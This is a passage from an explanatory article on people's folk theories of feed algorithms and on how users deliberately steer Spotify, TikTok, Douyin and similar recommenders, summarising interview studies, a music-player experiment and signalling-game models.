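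The students were no more hopeful about changing the companies. They wanted a say in how platforms work, and many thought companies should consult them, preferably in groups and through school. But one boy called the platforms "far too big", and another said "You're just a number in their system". A third suspected that the filters students were asking for would make the apps more addictive, which would suit the developers perfectly.

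### What people take the feed to be

Researchers have not agreed on a list of folk theories. *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories* sorts seven theories under agency, context, trust and feelings, based on surveys and interviews with 19 adult Spotify users in Canada and the United States. Another way to sort folk theories is by what people think the feed is, since that affects how they interpret a recommendation that seems wrong.

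The simplest explanation is that the feed is a record of the user's behaviour. The Irish girl who cited watch history held this view, and so did the Costa Ricans who saw Spotify as a machine. Siles and colleagues interviewed 30 heavy Spotify users aged 19 to 52, some of them students, and held focus groups with 22 more people aged 18 to 62. They asked the groups to draw how Spotify worked, and those who saw it as a machine mostly drew boxes and circles. These participants thought a bad recommendation meant that the system needed better data. The doctoral student who compared Spotify with Netflix deleted songs she disliked, and after a few years of this "training" she found that fewer recommendations surprised her.

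Other people see their feed as a mirror that should show who they are as well as what they did. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Crystal*, interviewed 24 TikTok users aged 18 to 43 at two community colleges and a private university in California. One said that TikTok showed her "everything from the corners of my mind". She and others liked a feed that reflected many sides of them and kept up as they changed. Another student was sick of Instagram's Explore page because it was still full of Disney, which she had loved at 16.

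A few students disliked seeing their feeds mirror interests they considered unhealthy, such as snack foods. The mirror theory also carries a risk that the record theory doesn't. Trattner's imagined user, whose feed kept showing posts about an illness after the worry had passed, could take them as a sign of an anxious nature.

In a third group of theories, the feed has intentions. Costa Rican listeners called Spotify a "buddy", a "stalker" and "a very annoying dude", and drew it with eyes, legs and, in one picture, the user's own hair. Most accepted being watched in exchange for good recommendations. One woman thought the friendliness was false and that Spotify was after money: "he is not feeling anything behind that smile". When Lee and colleagues asked Californian students what TikTok's algorithm would be like as a person, the students described a "people-pleaser", which some found obliging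 and others hollow or ensnaring. These answers show what kind of person came to mind, but are weaker evidence of how often students personify the feed when nobody asks.

A theory that personifies a system can still be partly right. The listeners who saw Spotify as a buddy thought it averaged the tastes of people similar to them in age or background. Those who saw it as a machine thought it refined its recommendations until they suited one person alone. Collaborative filtering does draw on other users, which the "buddy" theory included and the more technical-sounding one left out, although it compares users' behaviour rather than their age or background.

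Some TikTok users also believe that the algorithm actively suppresses content connected with marginalised groups. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 users in the United States who held this belief. They named race and ethnicity, body size, disability, class, LGBTQ identity and political affiliation. The researchers call the belief the Identity Strainer Theory because users picture the algorithm filtering out certain identities. Interviews can show what people believe and what the belief means to them, but not whether the suppression happens.

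Finally, some people treat a recommendation as fate, finding a personal revelation in a post and attributing it to a cosmic force working through the algorithm. Cotter and colleagues call this algorithmic conspirituality, from "conspiracy" and "spirituality". They describe a video in which the actress and director Natalie Morales tells how she came to direct a Hollywood film after years of rejection. The caption reads "If you're seeing this the algorithm wants you to follow your dream", and several viewers replied that they would.

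That paper develops the idea from example videos, but Cotter and De's later interviews give a better sense of what people believe. Everyone they interviewed understood to some degree that the For You page was a piece of technology, and they generally did not want to believe it was anything more. One called the idea "goofy". They were more inclined to believe it when a recommendation fitted extraordinarily well, when they were emotional, or when they already held spiritual beliefs. Cotter compares this to the way people read horoscopes. Some creators encourage the belief by pointing out that their video has no hashtags, as if TikTok could not have recommended it without them. But TikTok also uses other signals, so there are many ordinary reasons it could have recommended the video.

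### When an explanation is good enough to predict

A person can be wrong about how a feed works and still predict what it will show. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested when such predictions succeed. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States through two crowdsourcing sites and assigned each to one of 25 ranking algorithms, about 50 per algorithm.

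Participants first saw a feed of political posts from X, with posts the algorithm ranked very high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom. Nobody told them the ranking rule. They then looked at pairs of new posts and picked the one the algorithm would rank higher. They got feedback after each pair during practice, but not during the test. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

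Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm if it meets three conditions, and only then. It must be available, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind. It must be compact, so that a person can hold it as a single idea. And it must be aligned, which means that the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. These are five of the rules they tested:

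| How the algorithm ranked posts | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most severe toxicity, as scored by a deep-learning model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest share of commas in the punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus twenty times reposts, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most likes, with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

People predicted correctly 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it missed at least one. Even the hardest algorithm that met all three was easier to predict (79.6% accuracy) than the easiest of the others (61.6%). Meeting only one or two conditions brought no statistically significant benefit.

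Part of this result is nearly true by definition, because random noise makes any ranking harder to predict and an aligned algorithm is one that gives the answers a person would expect. The comma rule is more interesting because hardly anyone spotted it, though it is simple and regular, while people did well on toxicity scores from a neural network whose workings they could not have followed. Whether the software's behaviour matched an idea people already had mattered much more than how complicated the software was.

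Participants who missed the real rule guessed familiar ones. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other engagement, 44% thought it used them. More than 50 participants described adding factors to a theory after practice questions proved it wrong. Many ended up with a loose list of factors, such as views, reposts, dates and whether a post mentioned Trump or Biden. These lists were hard to disprove or use because participants didn't say how the factors combined.

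Some wrong theories still predicted the order of posts well. One woman put the post with fewer words first and got 87% right, although her algorithm used the ratio of likes, reposts and views in the table. In the main test of likes, ranking the same posts by replies or views gave the same order every time, so anyone who thought the algorithm used views did just as well as someone who correctly chose likes.

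This is a good reason to be cautious about what students conclude from their own feeds. Suppose a student thinks that likes drive the For You page. As long as she likes the videos she watches to the end, her predictions will be quite accurate, even if the feed is responding mainly to her finishing them. Her theory will fail when she watches an upsetting video to the end without liking it and then sees more like it, as in the fourth Irish scenario.

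The experiment did not include personalised feeds, and each participant spent about 20 minutes with an algorithm that never changed. Popowski and colleagues expect many real ranking systems to be hard to predict because they combine too many things. X's weighted sum of about sixty predictions isn't a single idea, and no post displays its dwell time. They also suggest that a personalised feed might be easy to grasp as "it picks what I like". That would help a student predict that a week of football videos will bring more football, but it wouldn't help much with which of two football videos comes first.

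### Practical knowledge or misconception?

Siles and colleagues treat folk theories as practical knowledge that gives people ways to act, express who they are and keep up relationships. They don't judge these theories by how well they match Spotify's code. Someone who deletes songs to train Spotify doesn't need to know the math behind its recommendations. Popowski and colleagues cite similar research, which found that partial explanations, each covering one piece of a system, are often enough for everyday decisions.

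Other researchers, including Zarouali and colleagues, look for misconceptions. One example is the belief that clearing the cache will change a feed; acting on it mostly wastes the user's time. Popowski and colleagues draw on both views. They accept that a correct fragment can guide someone well, but found that people were sometimes too confident in incorrect ones. They suspect this happens because people never combine the fragments into a complete explanation they could test.

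Using a real feed does little to correct these mistakes. Participants in the experiment found out at once whether a practice answer was right, but feed users don't get that feedback. A student who finishes, likes and shares a video, and then sees more like it, can't tell which of the three actions mattered. A wrong theory can therefore last a long time, especially if it predicts fairly well.

Someone who is right about one thing can also be wrong about something more important. "The more I watch of something, the more I get" is roughly correct and useful. The Dutch pupil's conclusion that not much happens in Israel was a more serious mistake than a wrong guess about likes would have been. Belief in fate can matter too, even if nobody uses it to make predictions. Cotter and her colleagues argue that "this is meant for you" makes a post more persuasive, because viewers feel that something is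 encouraging thoughts they already had.

Outsiders often don't know how TikTok's algorithm works, so they can't always tell whether a user's theory about it is a misconception. The users who believed that the algorithm filtered out marginalised people may have been wrong, or right about some groups and wrong about others. No one could find out from a single account, because any filtered posts would not appear there. Testing the belief would require the company's records, or a comparison of many accounts and posts that differed only in the trait thought to be filtered.

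## What users do to train a feed

The doctoral student in Costa Rica who deleted songs to "train" Spotify was acting on a theory about what the service would play next. A strategic user is someone who chooses how to respond to an item partly for its effect on later recommendations. Most strategic users don't need special settings. They like, search, linger and skip as everyone else does, but sometimes to influence what they see later.

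### Thirty-four users in China

Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 adults about how they influence their feeds. Twenty-five were aged 18 to 25, and 21 were students. Twenty-nine used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and 24 used Xiaohongshu (RedNote), which shows a page of posts for users to open. The interviews, held between December 2022 and April 2023, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The researchers labelled each behaviour participants described and its purpose, then counted how many people linked each behaviour to each purpose.

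Li and colleagues started from the usual division between explicit and implicit feedback, but it didn't fit what their 34 participants told them. Swiping past a video normally counts as implicit, yet 20 of the participants said they ignored or swiped past posts to get fewer like them. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that users consciously perform to influence recommendations, knowing that the platform may infer their interests from it.

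| What participants did to steer the feed | Type of feedback | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a post "Not interested" | Explicit | 21 |
| Ignored or swiped past a post | Intentional implicit | 20 |
| Searched for something new | Intentional implicit | 19 |
| Opened a post or its comments | Intentional implicit | 14 |
| Stopped using the app or switched to another | Intentional implicit | 12 |
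| Lingered on a post | Intentional implicit | 4 |
| Used or followed hashtags | Explicit | 4 |
| Reported a post or user | Explicit | 3 |
| Turned off personalisation | Explicit | 3 |
| Chose topics of interest | Explicit | 3 |
| Liked a post | Intentional implicit | 2 |
| Followed a user | Intentional implicit | 2 |
| Refreshed the feed | Intentional implicit | 2 |
| Blocked a user | Explicit | 2 |
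| Talked aloud for the app to overhear | Intentional implicit | 1 |

Likes and follows are classed as implicit here because people mostly used them to show appreciation, even though pressing either button states a preference. Sixteen participants followed accounts for ordinary reasons, and only two did it to steer the feed. This is surprising given how much confidence the Dutch and Irish pupils had in likes. The Chinese participants may have used likes differently, or the subject may not have come up.

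A deliberate swipe and a bored one look the same in the platform's data, but the difference matters when people act against their own tastes. The paper opens with a sketch of Ariela, a design student who quickly skips videos she usually enjoys because her feed has become repetitive. If the system treats her skips as dislike, it may give her the change she wants, but it also records something false about her taste. Li and colleagues add that recommender systems often interpret implicit feedback only as positive, in which case a skip would have no effect. That criticism applies less to TikTok, which lists skipping among its signals.

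The new category depends on people remembering why they swiped, and habit and intention are hard to separate afterwards. The researchers' counts include five cases of "unintentional" behaviour aimed at customising the feed, which is odd given their definition. They recruited partly through social media and referrals, which they acknowledge may have favoured engaged and educated users.

### Asking for more

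Users can like a post to get more of the same kind, or follow a person to see more from them. One woman in the Chinese study, who had followed 6,000 people, compared them to seeds and said she didn't care which company had produced them "as long as they grow into flowers". Both signals can be misleading, since people also like friends' posts out of politeness and keep following accounts they have lost interest in.

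Searching is a more direct way to introduce a new subject. One participant, tired of her feed, would search for something unrelated "to override the overwhelming content". But searches for things people need only once can also affect the feed. When the same participant looked up exam centres, she got posts about good-luck rituals, which she didn't believe in but which made her anxious. A master's student had searched for the anime series *Haikyuu!!* so often that the app kept showing it even after she moved on to another series and searched for that too.

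People linger on a video, finish it or rewatch it so that the system will infer strong interest. A doctoral student spent longer on snowboarding videos, his new interest, than on badminton, which the app had already registered as an interest. Another student finished one long video and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. Rewatching can also give a false signal, such as when someone replays a recipe because they missed a step. Stark (2026) warns against "hate watching" in the advice article *How to retrain your social algortithms* because someone who keeps watching a video they dislike is still engaging with it.

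Twelve of the Chinese participants commented on posts. None described commenting as a way to steer the feed, but it may still do so. A student who writes "this is nonsense" under a post hopes to correct it, and perhaps to see fewer posts like it. Her comment may have the opposite effect on her feed, because X's August weights favoured replies heavily over likes.

One doctoral student tried to train his feed by talking loudly about certain topics so that the app would overhear him. The young Costa Rican engineer who had "heard" that gadgets listen to people held a similar theory. Users can't easily disprove this theory by testing it, because anyone who talks about a subject all day has probably also searched for it or watched something about it.

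### Asking for less

Skipping a post quickly is the negative signal that takes the least effort, and one participant thought it worked well enough that he didn't need to press anything. But a skip doesn't show why the user rejected the post. One student liked fashion in general but not every style, so skipping a style they disliked could reduce fashion posts of every kind.

On a page of posts like Xiaohongshu's, users can also avoid clicking on a post in the hope that the system will infer that the subject doesn't interest them. However, they may also leave a post unopened because they never noticed it. Some people avoid clicks to deny a page traffic. Li and colleagues cite research by Emily van der Nagel (2018) on "screenshotting", in which people share a picture of a page for this reason, and on "voldemorting", in which they avoid typing a name or word.

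Pressing "Not interested" sends a clearer signal, although the system still has to infer how broadly to apply it. One woman found that it removed closely related posts but left loosely related ones. She suspected that the platform was "testing you by slightly reducing the frequency" to see whether she noticed. A master's student used the button to remove repetitive posts and make room for more unusual ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that it was the most effective explicit signal on TikTok, though it is hard to find in the app's interface.

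Twelve people stopped using an app for a while or switched to another, in one case to "let the recommendation system cool down". A master's student who had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI got many posts about AI, stopped using the app, and saw fewer when they came back. The break may have helped, but there may also have been less AI news by then.

### Keeping things out of the record

Users who delete their history hope the system will stop drawing conclusions from what they watched or played. Deleting all of it also removes evidence of interests they wanted to keep. If they delete only the viewing history, their likes and follows may still point to the same subjects.

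A student can keep one account for revision and another for entertainment, so that each has a more consistent history. This works only if she remembers to switch, because one evening of comedy on the revision account mixes the two again. The recommender also has less behaviour to learn from on each account than it would on a single one. The Dutch boy's incognito viewing on YouTube was a simpler version of the same idea.

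Private listening serves a similar purpose in music apps, but users can easily misunderstand what it hides and from whom. Spotify has recommended it for keeping certain tracks, such as "audio you fall asleep to", out of Wrapped, its year-end summary. A track left out of Wrapped may still be in the data used for recommendations, and excluding it from either is different from hiding it from friends.

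### Protecting a taste profile

Music makes this harder because people often play it for others or while doing something else. Suppose a student plays rain sounds for eight hours a night and chooses her own music for one hour a day. Rain then makes up eight-ninths of her listening time. A party or a sibling who shares her login can also distort her history. In Fortune (2025), a parent describes how a comic song their son had picked up at school became one of the household's most-played tracks of the year.

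Valiati, Lupinacci and Soares (2026) interviewed 38 Spotify users in Brazil for *Wrap your head around it*. They were aged 18 to 33, and most had some higher education. Many prepared for Wrapped, an annual list of a user's most-played songs and artists that is designed for sharing. Carlos, 23, played songs he was ashamed of on YouTube and avoided using Spotify when he was with a group of friends. Leo, also 23, usually started planning in September to make sure a particular track would appear. Sara, 29, was annoyed that a favourite song had missed first place the year before, so she now played it at the start and end of every session with her Taylor Swift playlist.

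These listeners were trying to influence a summary, and the effect on recommendations was incidental. Someone who repeats a song to improve their public image may also get more music like it, whether they want it or not, though Sara probably won't mind if Spotify plays her more Taylor Swift. Roberto, 21, by contrast, had played one song 115 times without thinking about Wrapped, and felt it had ruined his results. Several participants wished that Spotify could identify the listening that mattered to them. In *An algorithmic event* (Annabell and Rasmussen, 2025), university students in five creative workshops also discussed the limits of how Wrapped portrays them.

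Other listeners steer to influence what plays next. *Music streaming, cultural consumption and the everyday routines of algorithm management* (Ávila Torres and Beer, 2025) draws on interviews with 36 people in Mexico, aged 18 to 60, in 2016 and 2017. Ernesto, a 19-year-old student, would pick a starting song on YouTube and follow the suggestions until he "would end up with something totally different". Israel, a 20-year-old student, chose one song by an artist, let the service continue, and skipped whatever he didn't enjoy. María, an 18-year-old student, preferred YouTube partly because she couldn't skip songs in the free version of Spotify, where she would have had to pay to send one of the most basic negative signals.

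A listener can also use Ariela's trick and skip a song they like to avoid getting more of the same. This is risky in music because people return to favourite songs for years. They may skip one only because they don't want to hear it that day, but the system may then recommend less from that artist in general. A listener can signal that they want variety without rejecting the song by saving it to a playlist and starting the next session from something different. Raúl, a designer in Mexico City, did something similar. He let Apple Music choose during his drives, saved what he liked to a list of favourites, and went back to the list when he didn't feel like experimenting.

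### Better recommendations, privacy and escape

People use different techniques for different ends. Li and colleagues found 198 links between a behaviour and a purpose, counting each pair once per participant. Of the 105 involving unintentional behaviour, 60% were about simply enjoying content. Customising the feed accounted for 44 of the 58 links with intentional implicit feedback and 31 of the 35 with explicit feedback. Those 75 links break down as follows:

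| Purpose | Intentional implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant recommendations | 18 | 14 |
| More variety | 24 | 5 |
| Less inappropriate content | 2 | 10 |
| Privacy | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows both describe attempts to get better recommendations, but they can conflict, since a feed that fits someone's known interests more closely will often be less varied. People who wanted variety relied mainly on new searches, which can indicate what to add to a feed, while "Not interested" only indicates what to remove.

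For content that upset or offended them, participants mostly used the explicit options, which they considered quicker and more direct. They pressed "Not interested" on disturbing posts, and reported or blocked people over personal attacks. On a video feed, however, a student who opens a menu to reject a frightening video may have to keep it on screen while she finds the button. A fast swipe removes the video sooner but gives the system a vaguer signal. The upsetting videos did go away for the Irish boy who swiped quickly past them.

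Hiding is a separate aim because it can mean giving the system less information, even if the recommendations get worse. Many of the Chinese participants worried that apps monitored their chats or conversations, but only two had done anything to protect their privacy. Both had turned off personalisation, and one didn't know "whether it really worked". All three participants who had turned personalisation off eventually turned it back on because the feed had become less relevant and engaging.

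The Brazilians who hid songs were mostly worried about other people seeing what they played. Carlos's method works well for that, because his friends won't see an embarrassing song in his Wrapped. It protects his privacy from companies much less, since YouTube now has the record that Spotify lacks.

### The work involved, and why some people decline it

Li and colleagues argue that intentional implicit feedback takes less mental effort than explicit feedback because it doesn't interrupt browsing. That is true of a single swipe, but people who steer this way have to watch their own behaviour all the time, and they get no confirmation that anything has registered. Participants in the study described repeated attempts and slow results, and one said "You need to keep providing feedback". Someone who opens an app to relax may not want to treat every pause as an instruction to the feed.

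Some people don't train their feed because they like having the choice made for them. Raúl's commute could take two hours, and he was happy to press play and let his phone choose. Others worry but don't act. Sara's mother likes pagode, a style of samba, and during a visit Sara got "very anxious" that it would appear in her Wrapped. She wondered whether she should play more of other genres to compensate, but she did nothing to prevent it.

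Doubt that the controls work is another reason. One of the Chinese participants used "Not interested" less after its results disappointed her. In *Make-Do-With Listening*, Raffa studied musically skilled listeners in Italy, the UK and the Netherlands, who were dissatisfied with the ways of listening that streaming services offer. The study's subtitle includes the word "resignation", and people who are resigned to a service's limits have little reason to keep correcting it.

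Two students in China had more principled objections to "Not interested". One thought he shouldn't mark some posts, even when they didn't appeal to him, because they were "facets of the real world". The other feared that if many people marked a post, it might not reach those who needed it, so she swiped past instead. Her concern has some basis, at least on X, where complaints mainly affect what similar users see. But a swipe is also data, so swiping past a post only reduces the effect on other users.

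### One student's week

A hypothetical student wants her music app to recommend more instrumental music for revision and her video app to show fewer gym videos.

| Day | What she does | Signal | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Searches for "piano for studying" and saves three tracks | A search and three explicit signals | The system recommends famous piano pieces that distract her |
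| Tuesday | Starts from a saved track, lets the app continue, and skips songs with vocals | Plays and skips | She skips a singer she loves at other times |
| Wednesday | Swipes past five gym videos at once, but watches a sixth, about an injury, to the end | Five skips and one finish | The finish counts as interest in gym videos |
| Thursday | Presses "Not interested" on two gym videos, then searches for chemistry revision and finishes a video | Two explicit negatives, a search and a finish | The system also removes the running videos she enjoys |
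| Friday | Lets friends choose the music at a party from a friend's account | None on her own account | The friend's profile absorbs the party instead |
| Saturday | Goes to the gym and plays loud music from a workout playlist | An hour of plays | The app mixes workout songs into her study recommendations |
| Sunday | Falls asleep to rain sounds in private listening mode | Depends on how the service treats private listening | She forgets to turn it on, and the app logs a whole night of rain |

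She is most likely to misjudge Wednesday. She remembers skipping five gym videos but may not count the sixth, because she watched it to the end out of alarm. If the feed gives a lot of weight to finishing a video, that one could offset several of the skips.

Saturday is also difficult, because she still likes the gym but doesn't want to watch other people in it, and the video app gives her no simple way to say so. If she presses "Not interested" on every gym video, she may also lose the occasional useful one on technique, so she might do better to reject only the kind she dislikes most and swipe past the rest.

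## Experiments and models of users who act to shape their feeds

Interviews can show why people think they skipped a video, but not what they would have done if skipping had no effect on their feed. Experiments can get closer to this because researchers can change what people believe about a recommender system without changing the system. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They began with a mathematical model that distinguishes strategic users from naive ones, who respond to each item as if their response had no effect on later recommendations.

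### The naive user and the strategic user

In the model, a system shows a user one item after another, and the user responds to each. A response can combine several actions, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like". The symbols are:

- T: the number of items in the whole sequence, with t marking the position of one item in it
- Zₜ: the item at position t
- Bₜ: the user's response to that item
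- U(Zₜ, Bₜ): the payoff, or enjoyment, the user gets from responding to that item in that way
- A: the user's belief about how the algorithm turns past responses into later items
- π: a policy, meaning a rule for how to respond to any item that might come up

The naive user takes each item separately:

Naive policy: Bₜ = the response B that maximises U(Zₜ, B)

The strategic user picks one policy for the whole sequence:

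Strategic policy: π = the policy that maximises E[ Σ U(Zₜ, Bₜ) ], summed from t = 1 to t = T

E is the expected value, the average over all the sequences of items and responses that the user thinks could follow from π if the algorithm worked as A describes. When T is 1, there is no future to plan for, so the two policies are the same.

Cen and colleagues give the example of an Instagram user who would enjoy a cat video but expects that watching it will bring her too many more. Suppose that watching gives her 1 unit of enjoyment now but takes away 0.2 from each later item, because cat videos replace things she likes better. If T is 5, four items remain, so she would lose only 0.8 and she watches. If T is 10, she would lose 1.8, so she refrains. A naive user would watch in both cases.

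A user's belief about the algorithm matters as much as the number of items. If she thinks Instagram counts likes and ignores viewing time, she can watch a whole video without liking it and expect no effect on her feed. Two people with the same tastes can therefore leave different records because they hold different folk theories. The formula doesn't include the real algorithm, so a user who is wrong about it can still act strategically, though she may not get the feed she wants.

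The model keeps A fixed, whereas real users revise their theories as they go. It also adds up enjoyment one item at a time, which leaves out any liking for variety itself. But it gives two testable predictions. Strategic users should behave differently when they believe something different about the algorithm, and when their behaviour has more influence on what they see later. Neither change should affect a naive user.

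### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 adults through an online panel. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 with extreme results, leaving 657. About 45% were 35 or younger, and 70% used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart each song, or jump to another part of it. The researchers told half of them at the start that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend new music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes, and didn't mention recommendations.

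In the first session, everyone had to use the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no new information. The three groups and two incentives made six combinations.

The player chose the songs at random throughout. If the songs had depended on earlier responses, people might have behaved differently just because they were hearing different music.

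People who heard that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 among those who heard that listening time mattered. The table shows the estimated effect of each change in what people were expecting or had heard:

| Comparison | Songs liked or disliked | Skips in the first 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of recommendations, against no promise | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
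| "Likes matter", against no information | +2.9 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| "Listening time matters", against no information | −3.0 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People who thought the algorithm tracked listening time rated fewer songs than people with no information about it (last row). The description of listening time didn't mention likes, so the people with no information probably already assumed that likes count.

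The results on dwell time were much weaker. Cen and colleagues expected people to stay longer on songs they wanted more of and leave the others sooner, which would spread out their listening times without necessarily changing the average. The spread grew among people told that listening time mattered and shrank among those told that likes mattered, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Average listening time did not clearly change. Five minutes may also be too short to show the effect, since anyone who stays with one song for three minutes has little time left for the rest.

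The promise of recommendations led people to spend less time on each song and to vary that time less from song to song. They seem to have sampled songs quickly and rated them as they went, giving up some enjoyment to provide more information.

### Were people just obeying the experimenter?

If a researcher says that likes matter, participants may press "like" to be helpful. Cen and colleagues reply that this can't explain all their results. Each person saw only one version of the study's purpose, and the promise of recommendations gave no hint about which actions counted, yet it increased clicks on buttons that no instruction had mentioned. The promise also added 5.6 quick skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people, and there is no obvious reason why a wish to please would produce that difference.

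The reply is convincing for the promise of recommendations but less so for the descriptions of the algorithm. With the promise, someone who was merely more interested in the study might also have clicked more, but would have had less reason to rush through the songs. For the descriptions, Cen and colleagues cite the change in the spread of listening times as further evidence against obedience, but that result narrowly missed significance.

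The descriptions should have mattered more to people who expected recommendations, since the others had little to gain from adapting to the algorithm. The researchers found no strong sign of this. They suggest that people who wanted good recommendations relied on likes whatever the description said, because they knew them from other services. People who weren't promised recommendations may also have adapted out of habit, or to give the researchers accurate data about public taste. Trying to help the researchers would be a sensible response to the instructions, but it isn't the self-interested planning in the formula.

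For students, the main limitation is the participants' age. Cen and colleagues had planned to analyze people under 25 separately, but only 72 people that young took part, so they divided the sample at 35 instead. Both age groups adapted, and the only clear difference between them was in quick skips. The experiment gives no reliable estimate for college-age students, and it included nobody under 18. Because the songs were random, it also couldn't show whether participants' efforts would have improved a feed.

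### How many people say they do it

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. During the study, one participant liked a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to get more punk. Another tried to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube by liking things they disliked and leaving videos playing in an empty room.

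Other surveys have asked similar questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people's answers with those of AI imitations of them, and includes 591 people who answered questions about TikTok and Netflix. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed US TikTok users, most of them aged 30 to 59. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed American adults about social media, streaming and music services.

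| Survey | Respondents | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Participants in the music experiment | "Talking" to an algorithm or "hiding" things from it | 47% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | 234 TikTok users | Rating videos to get more or fewer like them | 53% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | 392 Netflix users | The same for films and programmes | 54% |
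| Haupt and colleagues | 100 TikTok users | Doing anything to curate the feed | About 60% |
| Fedorova and colleagues | 100 adults | Ever interacting with an item to get it recommended | 68% |

Deliberate steering seems to be common among adults who take online surveys, but the exact percentages are less informative. Someone who has done it only once can answer yes to a question that begins "Have you ever", and the question about talking and hiding included examples that may have prompted people to remember such behaviour. Cen and colleagues also had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. The 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the classification was quite unstable.

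How users steer their feeds varies between services. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 51% of TikTok users but only 31% of Netflix users said they reacted to unwanted content by scrolling past it faster or changing how they treated other content. TikTok users may do this more because they have to deal with each video as it arrives, while Netflix users can ignore a title on a page of many. Only 11% of the TikTok users said they watched or liked things just to be polite or to support the creator.

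### Why unusual tastes may need exaggerating

A student whose tastes overlap with everyone else's gives the system very little evidence of what makes her different when she watches something popular. Haupt and colleagues study this as a signalling game, a model in which one side knows something and makes sacrifices to convey it to the other. Here the user knows her tastes and conveys them by watching things she doesn't like or skipping things she does.

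The game has three phases:

1. The platform commits to a rule for turning a user's viewing record into recommendations.
2. In a "cold start", the platform shows a new user a mixture of content. The user chooses how often to watch each type, though chance also affects what ends up in the record.
3. The platform applies its rule and recommends one type of content.

Suppose there are equal numbers of football, comedy and chess videos. Football fans enjoy every football video, nine in ten comedy videos and no chess videos. Chess fans enjoy nine in ten chess videos, nine in ten comedy videos and no football videos. Both groups care twice as much about the recommendations as about the cold start. The labels are invented, but the structure comes from Haupt and colleagues' main example.

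They show that the following behaviour can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Football fans watch what they enjoy. Chess fans watch every chess video, including those they dislike, and skip all the comedy. The platform recommends chess to anyone who has watched any chess or has watched nothing, and football to everyone else.

Chess fans skip comedy in case they finish the cold start with no chess in their record. If a chess fan in that position has watched one comedy video, the platform will take her for a football fan. If her record is empty, it will guess chess, because football fans watch two types of video and are less likely to end up with an empty record. Watching chess videos she dislikes also helps, because it makes her record more likely to include some chess.

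This makes her look more stereotypical than she is, like someone who loves all chess and has no interest in comedy. When every chess fan exaggerates, the platform comes to expect it, and someone who watches chess in moderation looks less like a chess fan. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, a member of the exaggerating group would be at least as well off if all its members behaved naturally.

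This happens even though the platform and its users have the same goal in the model. The problem arises because the platform assumes that what users watch shows what they like. In this example, a platform that showed everyone comedy would do nearly as well as one that personalised perfectly, and users wouldn't need to pretend to have different tastes.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The model assumes that users know the platform's rule, which real users can only guess at. It also assumes that the platform learns only during the cold start, while real feeds keep learning and could correct an early mistake. Group size matters too. If chess fans were rare, a user with an empty record would probably be a football fan, so chess fans would gain nothing by skipping comedy. The model therefore shows only that people with minority tastes can have a reason to exaggerate.

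The survey gives some evidence that users act to shape their feeds. One respondent was careful to finish videos in the "correct category" even when they weren't interesting. Haupt and colleagues also asked people what they would watch to get more sport in their feeds. Most chose videos about beard trimming or weight loss over alternatives such as dog training. Across this and similar questions, more than half explained their choices by what is traditionally seen as content for men or for women. If people steer this way in practice, a woman who wants more sport may signal to the system that she is a man.

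Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies. A platform could give more weight to minority tastes than the raw data suggest, at the risk of misjudging more people in the majority. It could promise not to draw conclusions about users from universally popular content, so that chess fans could enjoy comedy freely, though its recommendations might get slightly worse because it would have less evidence. Finally, it could choose better content for the cold start, favouring items that people will probably enjoy and that reveal differences between them.

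### Promoting a book or a song together

Some users try to change what other people see. Fedorova and colleagues cite a May 2020 protest in which TikTok users supported Black creators against what they regarded as censorship, and later efforts by readers on TikTok to promote books by marginalised authors. Participants believed that the algorithm held this content back, and they interacted with the content to get it shown to more people.

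In Fedorova and colleagues' survey of 100 adults, 32 had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Of the 20 who had interacted for this reason, 16 wanted to promote sources they liked or supported. Among the 20 who held back, some were trying not to spread political posts or misinformation, much like the student in China who worried about how her "Not interested" would affect others.

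The model treats a recommender system as a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell contains a rating, which stands for all of that user's interaction with that item. The system can't learn every rating, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table. A pattern's singular value measures its strength, and the system drops any pattern whose singular value is at or below a set limit.

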